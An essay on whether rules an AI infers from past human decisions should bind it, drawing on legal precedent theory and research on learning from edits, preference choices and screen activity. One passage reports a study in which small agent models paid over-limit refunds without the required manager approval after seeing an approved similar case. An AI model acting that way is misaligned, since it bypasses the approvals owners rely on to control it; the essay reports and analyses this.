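# Should rules an AI infers from past human decisions bind its future behaviour?

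## What would it mean for an inferred rule to bind an AI?

AI systems increasingly infer rules from the past decisions of the people they work for. A program finds a pattern in a company's past approvals, or in an editor's changes to the program's drafts, and applies it to the next case. Nobody wrote the pattern down as a rule, and the people who made the decisions may not know it exists. How much force it should have is an open question. Legal philosophers have long worked on a version of this question, because courts also have to settle what an old decision means for a new case. Computer scientists began studying it more recently.

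For example, a shop's AI assistant might handle refund requests using, as its guide, a log of requests that the owner decided herself. So far the log has two entries.

- Entry 1: a regular customer returned a damaged item after the deadline. The owner paid the refund.
- Entry 2: a regular customer returned an expensive item. The owner refused.

A damaged item and a regular customer count in favour of a refund, while lateness and a high price count against it. Researchers who model reasoning from cases call such features *factors*. The assistant might derive the rule "refund regular customers for damaged items, even when they are late" from entry 1, and "refuse refunds on expensive items" from entry 2. Other rules would also fit these entries, but suppose the assistant has settled on these two.

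### Records, instructions and habits

The log is a *decision record*, meaning any stored trace of what people decided. The simplest kinds are approvals and refusals, which give an outcome without a reason. An edit to a draft shows what a person preferred to that one draft. A correction shows that something was wrong, though often not how widely the complaint applies. A decided case, such as one from a court or a complaints board, may include reasons. Real businesses keep all of these mixed together. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems can build a customer-service agent from a company's documents, and its simulated companies provide support transcripts, email threads and case ledgers. In some of the tasks, a simulated client also has requirements that appear in no document, and the builder can learn them only by asking.

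An *inferred rule* is a general rule that a system derives from a record of decisions and that nobody stated as a rule. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large example from a logistics carrier. Software recorded two expert auditors working on 555 cases, and a language model distilled the recordings into a document. After repeated correction, the document contained 62 rules for approving or rejecting claims. Some of its content had never been in any manual. For example, a comment beginning with "C:" meant that the reviewer was reassigning liability, which amounted to an approval.

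A person chooses the words of a stated instruction, whereas the system chooses those of an inferred rule. If the shop's owner writes "no refunds above £200 without my say-so", she can explain what she meant, and people can hold her to it. Some products already keep the two separate. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, distinguishes instruction files, which people write, from notes that Claude writes for itself from users' corrections and the approaches they confirm. The scheduling assistant in *DoubleAgents* (2025) works from plain-language policies and refines them when a user clarifies a situation they failed to cover. It summarises the user's edits in a separate history, which it consults when it plans.

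Past decisions can also shape an AI in a third way, through training that leaves no rule to read. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) trains a language model on 4,270 past support conversations, using the human operators' replies as the reference answers. This training disposes the model to answer in certain ways, but a shop owner could not read that disposition and delete a part they disagreed with. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares training data to the past decisions that guide a judge, which is a fair account of how the data influences the model. But a judge can think an old decision is wrong and follow it anyway. The model's disposition is what it is likely to do, and there is nothing separate from that disposition for it to follow or refuse.

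A past decision can also influence a model within a single session without having any authority. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, gave small language models queues of requests to carry out, some of them refunds. A refund over the approval limit needed a manager's approval. In one version of the queue, the model first met an over-limit refund that a manager had approved; in the other, it met an ordinary refund instead. Both versions later included an over-limit refund that no manager had approved. Across refunds and two other kinds of task, the share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1% in the worst-affected model when a similar, approved item came first. It fell in all 13 models, though by only 0.3 points in the least affected. The earlier decision was the model's own and was correct, but nobody had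 given it any authority over the later one. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested, which suggests that the models were carrying an action over from one item to the next without checking whether it still applied. A system that repeats a past decision may therefore not be following a rule.

### Advisory, presumptive and binding

The *standing* of a rule is the force it has when a new case arises. It does not depend on the wording, since "Refuse refunds on expensive items" could be a hint or an order. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argues that a rule is less a thing than a status that a generalisation has for the people who use it to make decisions (Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*).

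Suppose a regular customer wants to return an expensive item, undamaged and within the deadline. This new request matches entry 2 on every factor in the log. But the assistant has also read emails in which the owner worries about losing her regulars, and it concludes from them that a refund would serve the shop better.

If the rule is *advisory*, the assistant weighs it as evidence of what the owner wants and has no duty to follow it. Here it weighs a single refusal, made for reasons nobody recorded, against several emails, and it pays. Schauer calls such a generalisation a rule of thumb, meaning that it gives no reason of its own for a decision once the purposes behind the rule favour a different one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes a similar idea as theoretical authority. A past decision has theoretical authority to the extent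 that the circumstances in which someone made it give good grounds for thinking it correct.

If the rule is *presumptive*, the assistant follows it unless it can name a relevant difference or a person says otherwise. The emails give it reason to think that the owner decided entry 2 badly, but they don't show a relevant difference between that request and this one. The assistant therefore still follows the rule and refuses, or it asks the owner. If the item had arrived broken, the assistant could name the damage as a relevant difference and pay the refund, because entry 2 involved no damage and damage counts in favour of a refund.

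If the rule is *binding*, the assistant follows it in every case the rule covers until someone with authority changes it. It refuses both the undamaged item and the broken one. It can tell the owner that refusing the broken one looks like a mistake, but it can't act on that view.

Presumptive standing is the hardest of these to define. Schauer's formula is looser than the one above. The decider follows the rule "unless or until you have a reason of great strength" for doing otherwise, and that reason need not be a difference between two cases. One objection is that nobody can know whether such a reason exists without looking at everything that bears on the case, and a decider who does that is no longer relying on the rule. Schauer answers, tentatively by his own account, that a quick look is enough, and the decider follows the rule unless she notices something too obvious to miss. The legal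 philosopher Gerald Postema objected that this is just ordinary weighing, with the value of having rules included as one consideration. Schauer replied that someone who merely weighs can decide that the rule has no value today, whereas under a presumption the rule keeps some weight in every case, even where the reason for having it is absent.

That reply arguably matters more for an AI than for a judge, because a language model can write a plausible reason for an exception to almost any rule in seconds. A duty to name a difference restrains the shop's assistant only if something outside it checks whether the difference is relevant.

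### When a rule really binds

A rule binds only if it can require an act that the decider would not otherwise choose. Schauer treats this as the defining feature of rule-following in general, and *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* applies the same test to past decisions. A binding precedent (a past decision that later deciders must follow) holds even for a decider who thinks it was wrong, whereas an analogy with an earlier case helps a decider reach the best decision now.

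Only cases where the rule conflicts with the assistant's own judgement can show whether the rule binds the assistant. If it refuses a hundred refunds on expensive items, and would have refused them all on its own judgement, the refusals do not show whether the rule had any force.

A binding rule will also produce some results that are bad even when judged by the rule's own purpose. Schauer's example is a minimum driving age of sixteen, which excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and allows some reckless adults to drive. The owner may have refused the refund in entry 2 because people were buying costly things, using them for a weekend and returning them. Refusing a refund on an item that arrived broken does nothing to stop that, but if the rule is binding, the customer still loses the money.

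Building an inferred rule into software constrains what happens, but it doesn't settle whether the rule binds the AI, because the software works whether or not the assistant gives the rule any weight. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes the usual design, in which an assistant proposes a refund and a separate rule allows it or blocks it, for example because it exceeds an authority limit. Claude Code has a similar division. According to Anthropic, Claude treats both the instructions people write and the notes it infers as "context, not enforced configuration", and anyone who wants to block an action whatever Claude decides should use a hook, a command that runs automatically at a fixed point. Such gates work better for prohibitions than for duties, because they can stop a payment that entry 2 rules out but can't produce the payment that entry 1 calls for if the assistant never proposes it.

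Fixed code doesn't make a rule right either, since it applies the rule every time, even when the rule shouldn't apply. At the logistics carrier, Zha and colleagues tested similar rule content in two forms on the same benchmark of about a thousand past cases. As a program it matched the experts' decisions 79.6% of the time, and as text for a language model to read, 69.8%. The comparison is not clean, as they acknowledge, because the program also had 22 days of engineering behind it. On a separate set of 139 cases, the program scored 74.1% and a language model with a minimal prompt scored 82.7%.

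### Which cases, which deciders, whose power to change it

"The rule is binding" leaves three things unsaid, and arguments about inferred rules often run them together.

A rule's *scope* is the range of people, tasks, places and times to which it applies. The refund log comes from one owner and one shop, and perhaps from one bad month for returns. Whether "refuse refunds on expensive items" extends to a second branch, or to exchanges, is a question about scope, and it comes up even if the rule is only advisory. Claude Code keeps its inferred notes separately for each project and on one machine, while written instructions can cover a folder, a project, a user or a whole organisation. That is a sensible default, but it follows the layout of the files, which may not match what the user intended. A programmer who corrects Claude in one project may have meant the correction for that afternoon,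 or for everything she writes.

An inferred rule may bind some parties and not others. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), a formal model of how courts use past cases, treats a relevant earlier decision as potentially binding only if it came from a court with authority over the one now deciding. A decision of the UK Supreme Court can bind the High Court, but not vice versa. Similarly, a rule inferred from the shop's log may bind the assistant but not the owner. It would be strange for the assistant to tell her that she can't be generous today because of entry 2. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people do not normally take their own past decisions to commit them unless something special has happened, such as another person relying on what they did. A customer who heard about entry 1 and bought something because of it might have a complaint.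 At the logistics carrier, the rules already bind only the program. It applies them without exception, while the human auditors use its answers only as a reference and still review every case.

A decider who can rewrite a rule whenever she disagrees with it is not bound by it, however strict the wording. Claude's inferred notes stay in place until the user or Claude edits or deletes them, so even a note that read "always refuse" would not bind Claude. The assistant's rule would bind the assistant only if the power to change it belonged to someone else, presumably the owner.

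Even then, an inferred rule is hard to protect. At the carrier, the system starts revising its rules after about five similar errors, counted as departures from the auditors' own decisions, and tests the revised rules on past cases before adopting them. The auditors can therefore change a rule without any of them intending to. Suppose the shop's owner refunds an expensive, undamaged item herself. She may have changed her policy, made an exception for a friend or pressed the wrong button. If she had written the rule, it would stand until she rewrote it. Because she didn't, the assistant has to decide whether her refund changes the rule or only departs from it, which gives the assistant part of the power to change a rule that was supposed to bind it.

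## How does a machine turn past decisions into a rule?

The shop's assistant derived the rule "refuse refunds on expensive items" from the owner's decision to refuse one customer a refund on one item. The assistant guessed that price was her reason and that the next expensive item should get the same answer. Every method of inferring rules has a step like this, which turns a guess about one case into a statement about many and loses some of the detail. The methods differ a lot in who makes the guess and whether anyone can check it before the system acts on it.

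### Verdicts from experts

In some early systems, people did most of the guessing. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises on one medical dilemma. When a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker recommended, should the worker accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind?

An ethicist scores both options in a case on three duties (preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy), from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction, and states which option is right. The program subtracts the wrong option's scores from the right option's, which turns each case into three numbers. In one case, a patient's long-standing religious beliefs lead him to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. The right option is to accept his refusal rather than try again to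 change his mind. Accepting scores 4 points lower on preventing harm, 4 lower on doing good and 3 higher on respecting autonomy, so the case becomes (−4, −4, 3).

The program then applies inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover every right answer in the examples and no wrong one. From four cases it produced four clauses. Each clause is a set of minimum scores, and an option wins if it satisfies any one clause. In plain English, the rule is that the worker should try again if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or cost the patient a large benefit. The dilemma has 18 possible cases, and the clauses also covered the 14 that the program had not seen.

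The program receives only the scores for the antibiotic case, without the religion or the infection, so it treats any other refusal with the same scores as the same case. A person reduced the case to scores, and people can question how that was done. The program itself goes beyond the evidence when it generalises a case into a clause. In another training case, a patient has heard false rumours about a medicine that would only ease some symptoms of a virus, and the right answer is again to accept. That case is scored (0, −2, 2), but the clause built on it covers everything from (−1, −3, −1) upwards. Anderson and colleagues call this kind of extension "somewhat speculative" and keep it until someone finds a counterexample.

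That clause is worse than speculative, because it counts an option as better even when it is one point worse than its rival on all three duties. The mistake never shows up in this dilemma, because the two options always differ by at least two points on autonomy. But the researchers planned to try the rule on other dilemmas involving the same duties, where it might. Anyone who reads the clause can at least find the mistake.

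MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties. Its successor, *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), lets the ethicist name the relevant features as cases come in. If two cases have the same features to the same degree but opposite verdicts, GenEth flags a contradiction. If both verdicts are right, the ethicist has to say what distinguishes the cases. Suppose the shop's owner had refunded one regular customer for a damaged item returned late, and refused another in the same position. A program like GenEth would make her explain the difference, whereas newer methods mostly guess what it is.

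In one of GenEth's examples, the system learns when a car should take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should not interfere. From this case GenEth derived a rule based only on the driver's autonomy. In the second, the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, so GenEth had to add a clause about staying in lane. After six cases the rule had five clauses. GenEth linked each clause to the cases it covered, so anyone who disliked a clause could look up the verdicts it was based on.

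Five ethicists later answered 28 questions across four such domains, and their answers matched GenEth's 123 times out of 140. This result somewhat overstates how well the system performs, because about 60% of the questions came from its training cases and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. Without that person's answers, the figure is 95 out of 112, or about 85%.

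### Edits to drafts

Hand-scoring every case is too slow for ordinary office work, and most people never explain their decisions to a program at all. They just fix the draft. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, tried to learn from those fixes with a method called CIPHER. It works in a loop:

1. The user supplies a document to summarise, or notes to turn into an email. CIPHER finds the most similar past documents and retrieves the preferences it wrote down for them.
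2. A language model merges these into one description, such as "bullet points, brief", and writes a draft that follows it.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. CIPHER counts the tokens (roughly, word fragments) that the user inserted, deleted or replaced. If the count is small, it treats the draft as approved and stores the description it has just used. If the count is large, it asks the model what preference would best explain the edit, and stores the answer.

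In the last step, the model writes the general statement, a description of what this user likes based on one draft and one revision. CIPHER stores that description with a numerical representation of the document but doesn't store the edit, so nobody can use its memory to check the description against what the user changed. When the user edits a draft only lightly, CIPHER adds another copy of the old guess, although the user may never have seen that guess. Gao and colleagues point out that a user could read and correct the stored preferences, but their experiments don't test whether anyone would.

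In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated a user whose hidden preferences depended on each document's source. For example, the user wanted Wikipedia pages as brief bullet points and news stories retold for young children. CIPHER received the documents but not their sources. Over 200 rounds, it reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails compared with a system that learned nothing. A system that knew the true preferences needed only about a fifth as much editing as CIPHER in both tasks.

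CIPHER can evidently reduce editing without finding the right rule. Gao and colleagues checked whether each inferred preference was closer to the true one than to the user's preferences for other kinds of document. For the most accurate versions, it was closer 57% of the time for summaries and 49% for emails, compared with 20% and 25% for guessing. For the version that saved the most editing on emails, it was closer only 36% of the time.

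The results depended heavily on which documents a preference was applied to. Two simpler methods inferred a single preference and applied it to every document. This helped with emails, but on summaries the user had to edit 20% more with one method and 35% more with the other than with no learning. CIPHER's retrieval step is meant to avoid this problem, but it works imperfectly. For abstracts of scientific papers, the simulated user wanted a tweet-like style with emojis. CIPHER's descriptions of that preference included bullet points by round 20 and still did in round 193. CIPHER may have picked these up from Wikipedia pages, for which the user did want bullet points, because it merges preferences from documents that look alike.

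*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) argues against treating light edits as approval. A yes-or-no signal can't distinguish a draft that meets 65% of someone's preferences from one that meets all of them, and a draft also influences whoever edits it. The paper's method, PROSE, learns from text that the user wrote independently. It generates its own version of the same text, compares the two, revises its description of the user's preferences and tries again, up to five times. It then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", scores each part against the user's earlier writing, and removes those without enough support.

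That last step comes closer than anything else in this line of work to testing whether a preference guessed from one case should apply generally. In one example it removed "include personal details about characters", which fitted only one passage. On a scale where 0% means writing with no knowledge of the user's preferences and 100% means full knowledge, PROSE scored 33 points higher than CIPHER. The checking step contributed less than 2 of those points. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues think it added little because the preferences it removed rarely affected the text. That may be true for writing style, but a wrongly generalised preference about who gets a refund would do more harm.

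Their results also give a rough measure of what is lost by writing down a rule. Averaged over four language models, showing the model the user's past texts directly, without a written rule, matched the user's preferences better than PROSE did (1.37 against 1.07, on a scale from −2 to 2). Using both together scored 1.49. With GPT-4o, the strongest of the four, PROSE was slightly ahead. So a written description left out something that was in the examples, though the loss may shrink as models get better at writing descriptions. But the description is much shorter, and a person can read and change it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) instead trains the model on users' edits, which leaves no description to read or change.

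Nearly all of these numbers come from simulated users, and there is some evidence that real users are harder to learn from. Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested simplified versions of the edit-learning methods on simulated users and then on 30 people in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. With simulated users, both methods beat the baseline after a single edit. With people, showing the model past edits produced no significant improvement. Keeping a written list of preferences produced a significant improvement, but Gröner and Chiou don't trust that result because the eight people in that group seem to have only cut sentences.

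The written preferences left out what mattered about many edits. The model correctly recorded that a user had "shortened the summary significantly", but not the lengths before and after, and later summaries got no shorter. It recorded little about which parts people removed, or why. The study also shows how ambiguous an unedited draft is. Gröner and Chiou excluded 16 participants who left the first summary unchanged, because they assumed these people weren't taking the task seriously, whereas CIPHER would have recorded all 16 as approvals. The study was small, used GPT-4o and left out CIPHER's retrieval step, so it doesn't show that CIPHER itself would fail with real people. I give more weight to the ambiguity, because a better model wouldn't remove it.

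### Choices between two answers

Many decision records contain only choices, with no edits. AI companies collect these in bulk by showing people two answers and asking which is better. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for compressing such choices into a short list of written principles. The method reverses constitutional AI, in which people write the principles first and a model then uses them to judge answers.

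A language model reads a pair of answers and a person's choice between them, then proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair. The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group at random. It then tests each remaining principle by asking a model which answer the principle favours in each pair, or whether the principle is irrelevant there. It drops principles that don't help to predict the choices or are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs, and keeps the best few of the rest.

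As in CIPHER, the program guesses a general rule in the first step, but this time it tests the guess against the whole record before adopting it. When Findeis and colleagues removed the testing and filtering steps, performance fell on every dataset they tried. With those steps in place, 65 choices were enough to learn some odd preferences. In one experiment, the researchers reversed people's choices, so that the answer they had rejected counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices by default and 66% when it followed the inferred principles. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so the effect of an inferred rule depends partly on which model applies it.

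The filter can remove important principles because it selects by frequency. If damaged goods made up one in twenty of the shop's refund requests, it would drop a principle about damage, however strongly the owner felt about it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the output as policy, because people often care most about getting rare cases right. The researchers still had a good reason for the threshold, since a principle that fits only a few pairs may be a fluke.

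A principle can also pass the test without anyone endorsing it. One candidate was to select the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to about 97% of the pairs in two large datasets and predicted people's choices 57% to 58% of the time. Presumably nobody set out to reward padding. Perhaps longer answers tended to contain more useful material, or perhaps people were skimming. Findeis and colleagues say that their principles correlate with the choices but may not be the reasons for them, and that quite different lists can fit the same record equally well. The padding principle is a useful warning about the data but would be a mistake as a rule for future answers, and the program can't tell these two uses apart, although a person reading the list can.

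### Watching someone work

The newest assistants can learn from a user's everyday activity, even when it includes no recognisable decision. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the user's screen and decides when to offer help. From recent screenshots, a model writes notes on what the user has been doing, what they probably intend and whether they would welcome help. Coco periodically turns sequences of these notes into propositions about the user, which it can revise later. Each proposition links to its supporting notes so that it can be checked against them, but the notes already contain guesses about intention.

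Coco learns its rules for offering help from what users do next. It counts an offer as correct if the user accepts it and as a mistake if the user rejects it. This alone would teach Coco to stay silent, since users never reject silence. So the model also rereads its notes for moments when the user repeated an operation, got stuck or asked an AI for help, and counts its earlier silence as a mistake. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these moments are possible openings for help, not confirmed preferences. For example, Coco could wrongly infer that someone who likes doing a repetitive job by hand wanted help. The model then compares its mistakes with correct decisions from around the same time, and writes rules into its own instructions.

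Ten people used Coco for a week, and its average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. F1 combines the share of its offers that people wanted with the share of wanted offers that it made. The true scores may be lower, because Coco could count a missed opportunity only if the user then asked for help. In a separate test on simulated users, the smallest model's score rose from 0.19 to 0.48, higher than the 0.39 it scored when given a description of the user's actual preferences. The unadapted model had hardly offered any help, and its rate of unwanted offers rose from 5% to 25% as it adapted.

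One of the researchers looked at the rules Coco had written during their own week of using it. By the second day, it had learned that a "TODO" on the screen often meant that help was welcome. By the fifth, it offered help when the user was filling in a TODO and stayed silent when they were scrolling through the document. By the seventh, it had also learned that the user wanted help filling a gap in a text but not adding material they had already verified.

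These refinements are sensible, and the rules are in plain language that a user could correct. Shao and colleagues recommend that products let people inspect, edit and reset what the system has learned, partly because it may mistake a passing habit for a lasting one. But the participants' instructions covered only rating Coco's offers and asking for help. If a user rejected an offer on the third day while scrolling past a TODO, they were turning down help at that moment, and the model had to infer whether the rejection had anything to do with scrolling, TODOs or the user's mood.

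## Why do courts follow past decisions, and do those reasons apply to an AI?

Courts also must work out what one decision means for the next case, but they have much more guidance than a rejected offer of help provides. In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, past decisions are themselves a source of law. A judge normally writes an opinion that sets out the facts, the disputed question of law, the reasoning, the ruling and the result. Settled rules determine which later courts must follow the ruling and who can undo it. The shop's refund log contains only some facts and a result, and nobody has agreed how the assistant should use it.

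### What courts have to follow

Lawyers call the doctrine of following past decisions *stare decisis*, Latin for standing by things decided. Lower courts must follow the decisions of the courts above them and cannot overrule those decisions, which means ending their force as precedent. Most appeal courts also follow their own earlier decisions, even after new judges have joined. But they can usually overrule one they think was wrong or, in many places, clearly wrong.

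The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the doctrine of precedent didn't have to cover mistaken decisions. Where the law allows more than one acceptable answer, a legal system could make later courts follow the first court's choice, but let them ignore its mistakes. This has some appeal for the refund log. If cash and store credit were both reasonable and the owner chose credit, the assistant would keep giving credit, but it wouldn't have to repeat her errors. The drawback is that the assistant would decide what counted as an error.

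Only the ground of a decision, which lawyers call the holding or *ratio decidendi*, binds later courts. Remarks made in passing are called *obiter dicta*. According to *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2022), most jurisdictions treat a statement of law as part of the holding only if the outcome depended on it. For example, a judge's passing remark about late returns in a case about damaged goods wouldn't bind later courts. This rule fits the view that courts exist mainly to resolve disputes and that their power to declare the law is a by-product.

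Judges rarely label the holding, so later courts have to find it. In a famous case of 1932, a woman said that she fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that the manufacturer owed her a duty of care although she had no contract with it. The bottle of ginger beer could be described as a drink, an article for human use, or a thing that could injure someone if carelessly made, and each description gives a rule of a different scope. Later judges could use the court's reasoning to choose among them. The shop's assistant has to make the same kind of choice about "expensive item" in entry 2, but the owner left no reasoning.

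Most court cases set no precedent, because the parties agree about the law and disagree only about what happened. Many refund decisions are probably like this. If the owner refused a refund because she thought the customer had broken the item, she was deciding what that customer did, and no rule about damaged goods follows from it. But in the log, that refusal would look the same as a change of policy.

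### From absolute to persuasive

The force of decisions that count as precedents varies a great deal between countries and has changed over time. In 1898, in a case about London's tramways, the House of Lords ruled that its own past decisions on points of law bound it and that only Parliament could correct them. Lord Halsbury accepted that this would sometimes cause hardship, but thought it would be far worse to let people reargue every question.

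In 1966 the House of Lords announced that it would still normally follow its past decisions but would depart from one when that seemed right. It promised to keep in mind the people who had made contracts or arranged their taxes on the basis of the old law. Lower courts still had to follow the House, much as a rule might bind the shop's assistant but not its owner.

In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, Schauer describes the English change as a move from absolute to presumptive precedent. As with his presumptive rules, a court needs better reasons to set such a precedent aside than it would have needed to decide the other way if there were no precedent.

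The US Supreme Court has long been willing to overrule itself. In 1954 it abandoned the "separate but equal" doctrine on racial segregation that it had accepted in 1896. In *Dobbs* (2022) it overruled *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and ended the constitutional right to abortion. As Caputo notes, the *Dobbs* majority called following precedent a norm but "not an inexorable command", while the dissenters accused it of abandoning stare decisis altogether.

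Most empirical studies find that precedent rarely explains how US Supreme Court justices vote, however often they cite it. Schauer names Justice Potter Stewart as one exception. Stewart dissented in 1965 when the Court struck down a ban on contraception, but he accepted that decision as a precedent in *Roe* and voted with the majority. His earlier dissent makes his vote in *Roe* good evidence that the precedent constrained him.

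Persuasive authority is at the weak end and corresponds to advisory standing. An English judge may adopt an Australian decision's reasoning but has no duty to. Sherwin doubts that judges can defend reasoning by analogy from past cases, but still thinks consulting those cases helps them by widening their view. An assistant can benefit in the same way by reading the log for situations it wouldn't have thought of and then deciding for itself.

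Civil-law systems, which are built on codes, treat past decisions differently. In France, the official view is that courts apply the law and do not make it. French law on civil wrongs rests on a handful of short articles in the civil code, and a court must cite at least one of them. Lawyers constantly cite earlier cases to the courts, but the judgments don't mention them. A single decision carries little weight, but a settled line of similar decisions, known as *jurisprudence constante*, carries a lot. Some countries have set the number of decisions required. Mexico's Supreme Court traditionally needed five consecutive decisions to the same effect to create a binding rule, until a 2021 reform let it do so with one if enough judges agreed. Caputo suggests that alignment researchers might look into the civil-law version, citing a 1929 article by Robert Henry, who thought it simpler and more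 adaptable than stare decisis.

Waiting for a settled line of decisions would protect the shop from a rule based on one mistaken click. But a line of court decisions is good evidence partly because different judges, hearing different parties, reached the same answer. A line of approvals in a log may come from one busy person accepting whatever the assistant suggested, with each suggestion based on the previous approval. CIPHER's copies of its own guesses accumulated in much the same way. Requiring five approvals wouldn't help if all five were for the assistant's own suggestions.

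### Decisions that set no precedent

Courts and states also make many public decisions that do not bind anyone later. The clearest example is the unpublished opinion in the US federal courts of appeals. In 1964 the body that sets policy for the federal courts recommended publishing only opinions that had general value as precedent. The appeals courts now decide the large majority of their cases in opinions they label unpublished or non-precedential, although anyone can read them online.

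Judges have disagreed about whether a court may exempt its own decisions from precedent. In 2000 a panel of the Eighth Circuit ruled that the Constitution forbids it, but the full court vacated that ruling after the dispute became moot. A year later, the Ninth Circuit defended the practice in *Hart v. Massanari*, largely because writing a precedent takes more care. Judges have to state the facts and the rule with absent parties and future disputes in mind, whereas an unpublished decision mainly tells people who already know the facts who won and briefly why. Since 2007 the federal rules have stopped courts from banning citations to new unpublished opinions, but each court still decides how much weight to give them.

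A click in an approval queue is even less like a precedent than these opinions. The owner answered one customer, probably in a few seconds, and didn't think about how her answer would apply to a different case. If a court can decline to be bound by a reasoned decision from three judges because they didn't write it for later cases, it seems odd to bind an assistant to the owner's click.

International law suggests a second reason for doubt, which applies even when people have done the same thing many times. Customary international law consists of binding rules that grow out of what states do. A general practice creates such a rule only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it, a condition lawyers call *opinio juris*.

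The leading case is the North Sea continental shelf dispute, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1969. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany along a line equally distant from each country's coast, which would have left West Germany with a small share because its coast curves inwards. They pointed to about fifteen boundaries that other states had drawn this way. The Court replied that these examples didn't show that the states had felt obliged to use that method. It said that states almost always follow many customs of ceremony and protocol, but do so out of courtesy, convenience or tradition. It ruled that West Germany did not have to accept the line.

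Suppose the shop's owner has refunded twenty regular customers for damaged items they returned late. She may think of this as the shop's policy, or she may have chosen to be kind each time. The assistant has a policy to apply only in the first case, but the log would look the same in both.

The comparison has a limit, because the owner can't have felt bound by a policy that didn't exist yet. Lawyers have long puzzled over how a new custom can begin for a similar reason, since the first states to act can't correctly believe that the law already requires it. The assistant can more usefully ask the owner whether she now accepts the pattern as the way to handle such cases.

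There are two serious replies to the argument that a click was never meant to guide later cases. The first is that intention doesn't matter much in ordinary precedent. When the English Court of Appeal gives judgment on the spot, without time to polish the wording, the ruling still binds the courts below. The judges may not have been thinking about later cases, but they decide knowing that their rulings will apply to them. This suggests that a firm could turn clicks into something like precedents by telling its staff that later cases will follow them. The clicks would probably change, though, because an owner who knows that later cases will follow each kind decision may well be less kind.

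Some institutions let people prevent a decision from becoming a precedent by announcing that it is "not setting a precedent". This is useful only where people expect decisions to set precedents. Nobody attaches such a note to a click, so its absence from a log is not evidence that the person meant to set a precedent.

The second reply comes from Capps (2026), in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*. Sometimes a majority of a court agrees on who wins but not on why, and no single opinion controls. The conventional view is that such a decision binds only the parties. Capps argues that later courts subject to the precedent must still revise their beliefs as if the judgment was correct. If that is right, an outcome can matter without any reasons attached. Lamond (2006), however, argues in *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* that an earlier case has no weight as an analogy if the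 court finds no convincing rationale for it.

Capps's idea works quite well for the log, but it doesn't give the assistant a rule. If the assistant assumes that the refusal in entry 2 was correct, it can reject "always refund regular customers" as a description of what the owner wants. But it can't tell whether the price, the customer's manner or a suspicion of fraud made the refusal correct. Stevens (2020), in *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?*, says that an opinion gives determinate guidance if it makes clear enough which cases the precedent covers. A click doesn't make that clear. It is also less safe to assume that a click was correct than that a judgment was, since a court has heard both sides.

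So I think the argument counts against treating a rule drawn from clicks as binding, but it gives the assistant no reason to ignore the clicks.

### Why follow a decision you think is wrong?

When judges disagree with a past decision, the fact that it was carefully reasoned is not enough to justify following it. Legal theorists have offered several further justifications, and some apply to an AI better than others. How well they apply also depends on whether the AI acts for one user, a firm or the public.

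The most familiar argument for following past decisions, and probably the weakest, is that courts should treat like cases alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this argument where the law allowed either answer, because it would be unfair to pick one answer for the first person and another for the second. But the argument doesn't justify repeating a mistake. If one customer got a refund she wasn't due, that doesn't entitle the next customer to one.

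Schauer objects that any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so the maxim "treat like cases alike" gives no guidance until someone says which similarities matter. He thinks precedent mostly makes judges treat *unlike* cases alike, by ignoring even relevant differences for the sake of stability, predictability and restraint. Pass/fail grading similarly gives excellent and barely adequate students the same grade.

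The argument that like cases should be treated alike hardly applies to an AI with one user. Someone who wants bullet points on Monday and full paragraphs on Tuesday has wronged nobody. A firm owes its customers some consistency, though it can change its policies. The argument is strongest for a public body, where two people in the same position shouldn't get different benefits because different programs handled their claims. Lewis (2021), in *Precedent and the Rule of Law*, argues that courts always have a reason to follow precedent and that this is a minimum requirement of the rule of law. That reason could plausibly extend to software that decides claims for the state, but not to a writing assistant.

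Randy Kozel, whose book Schauer was reviewing, defends precedent as a way of getting consistent law from justices who disagree with one another. This reason may also apply to AI. One model can handle every case, while a legal system needs many judges. But firms replace their models often, and a new model may judge the same request differently from the old one. A record of past decisions could keep the two consistent.

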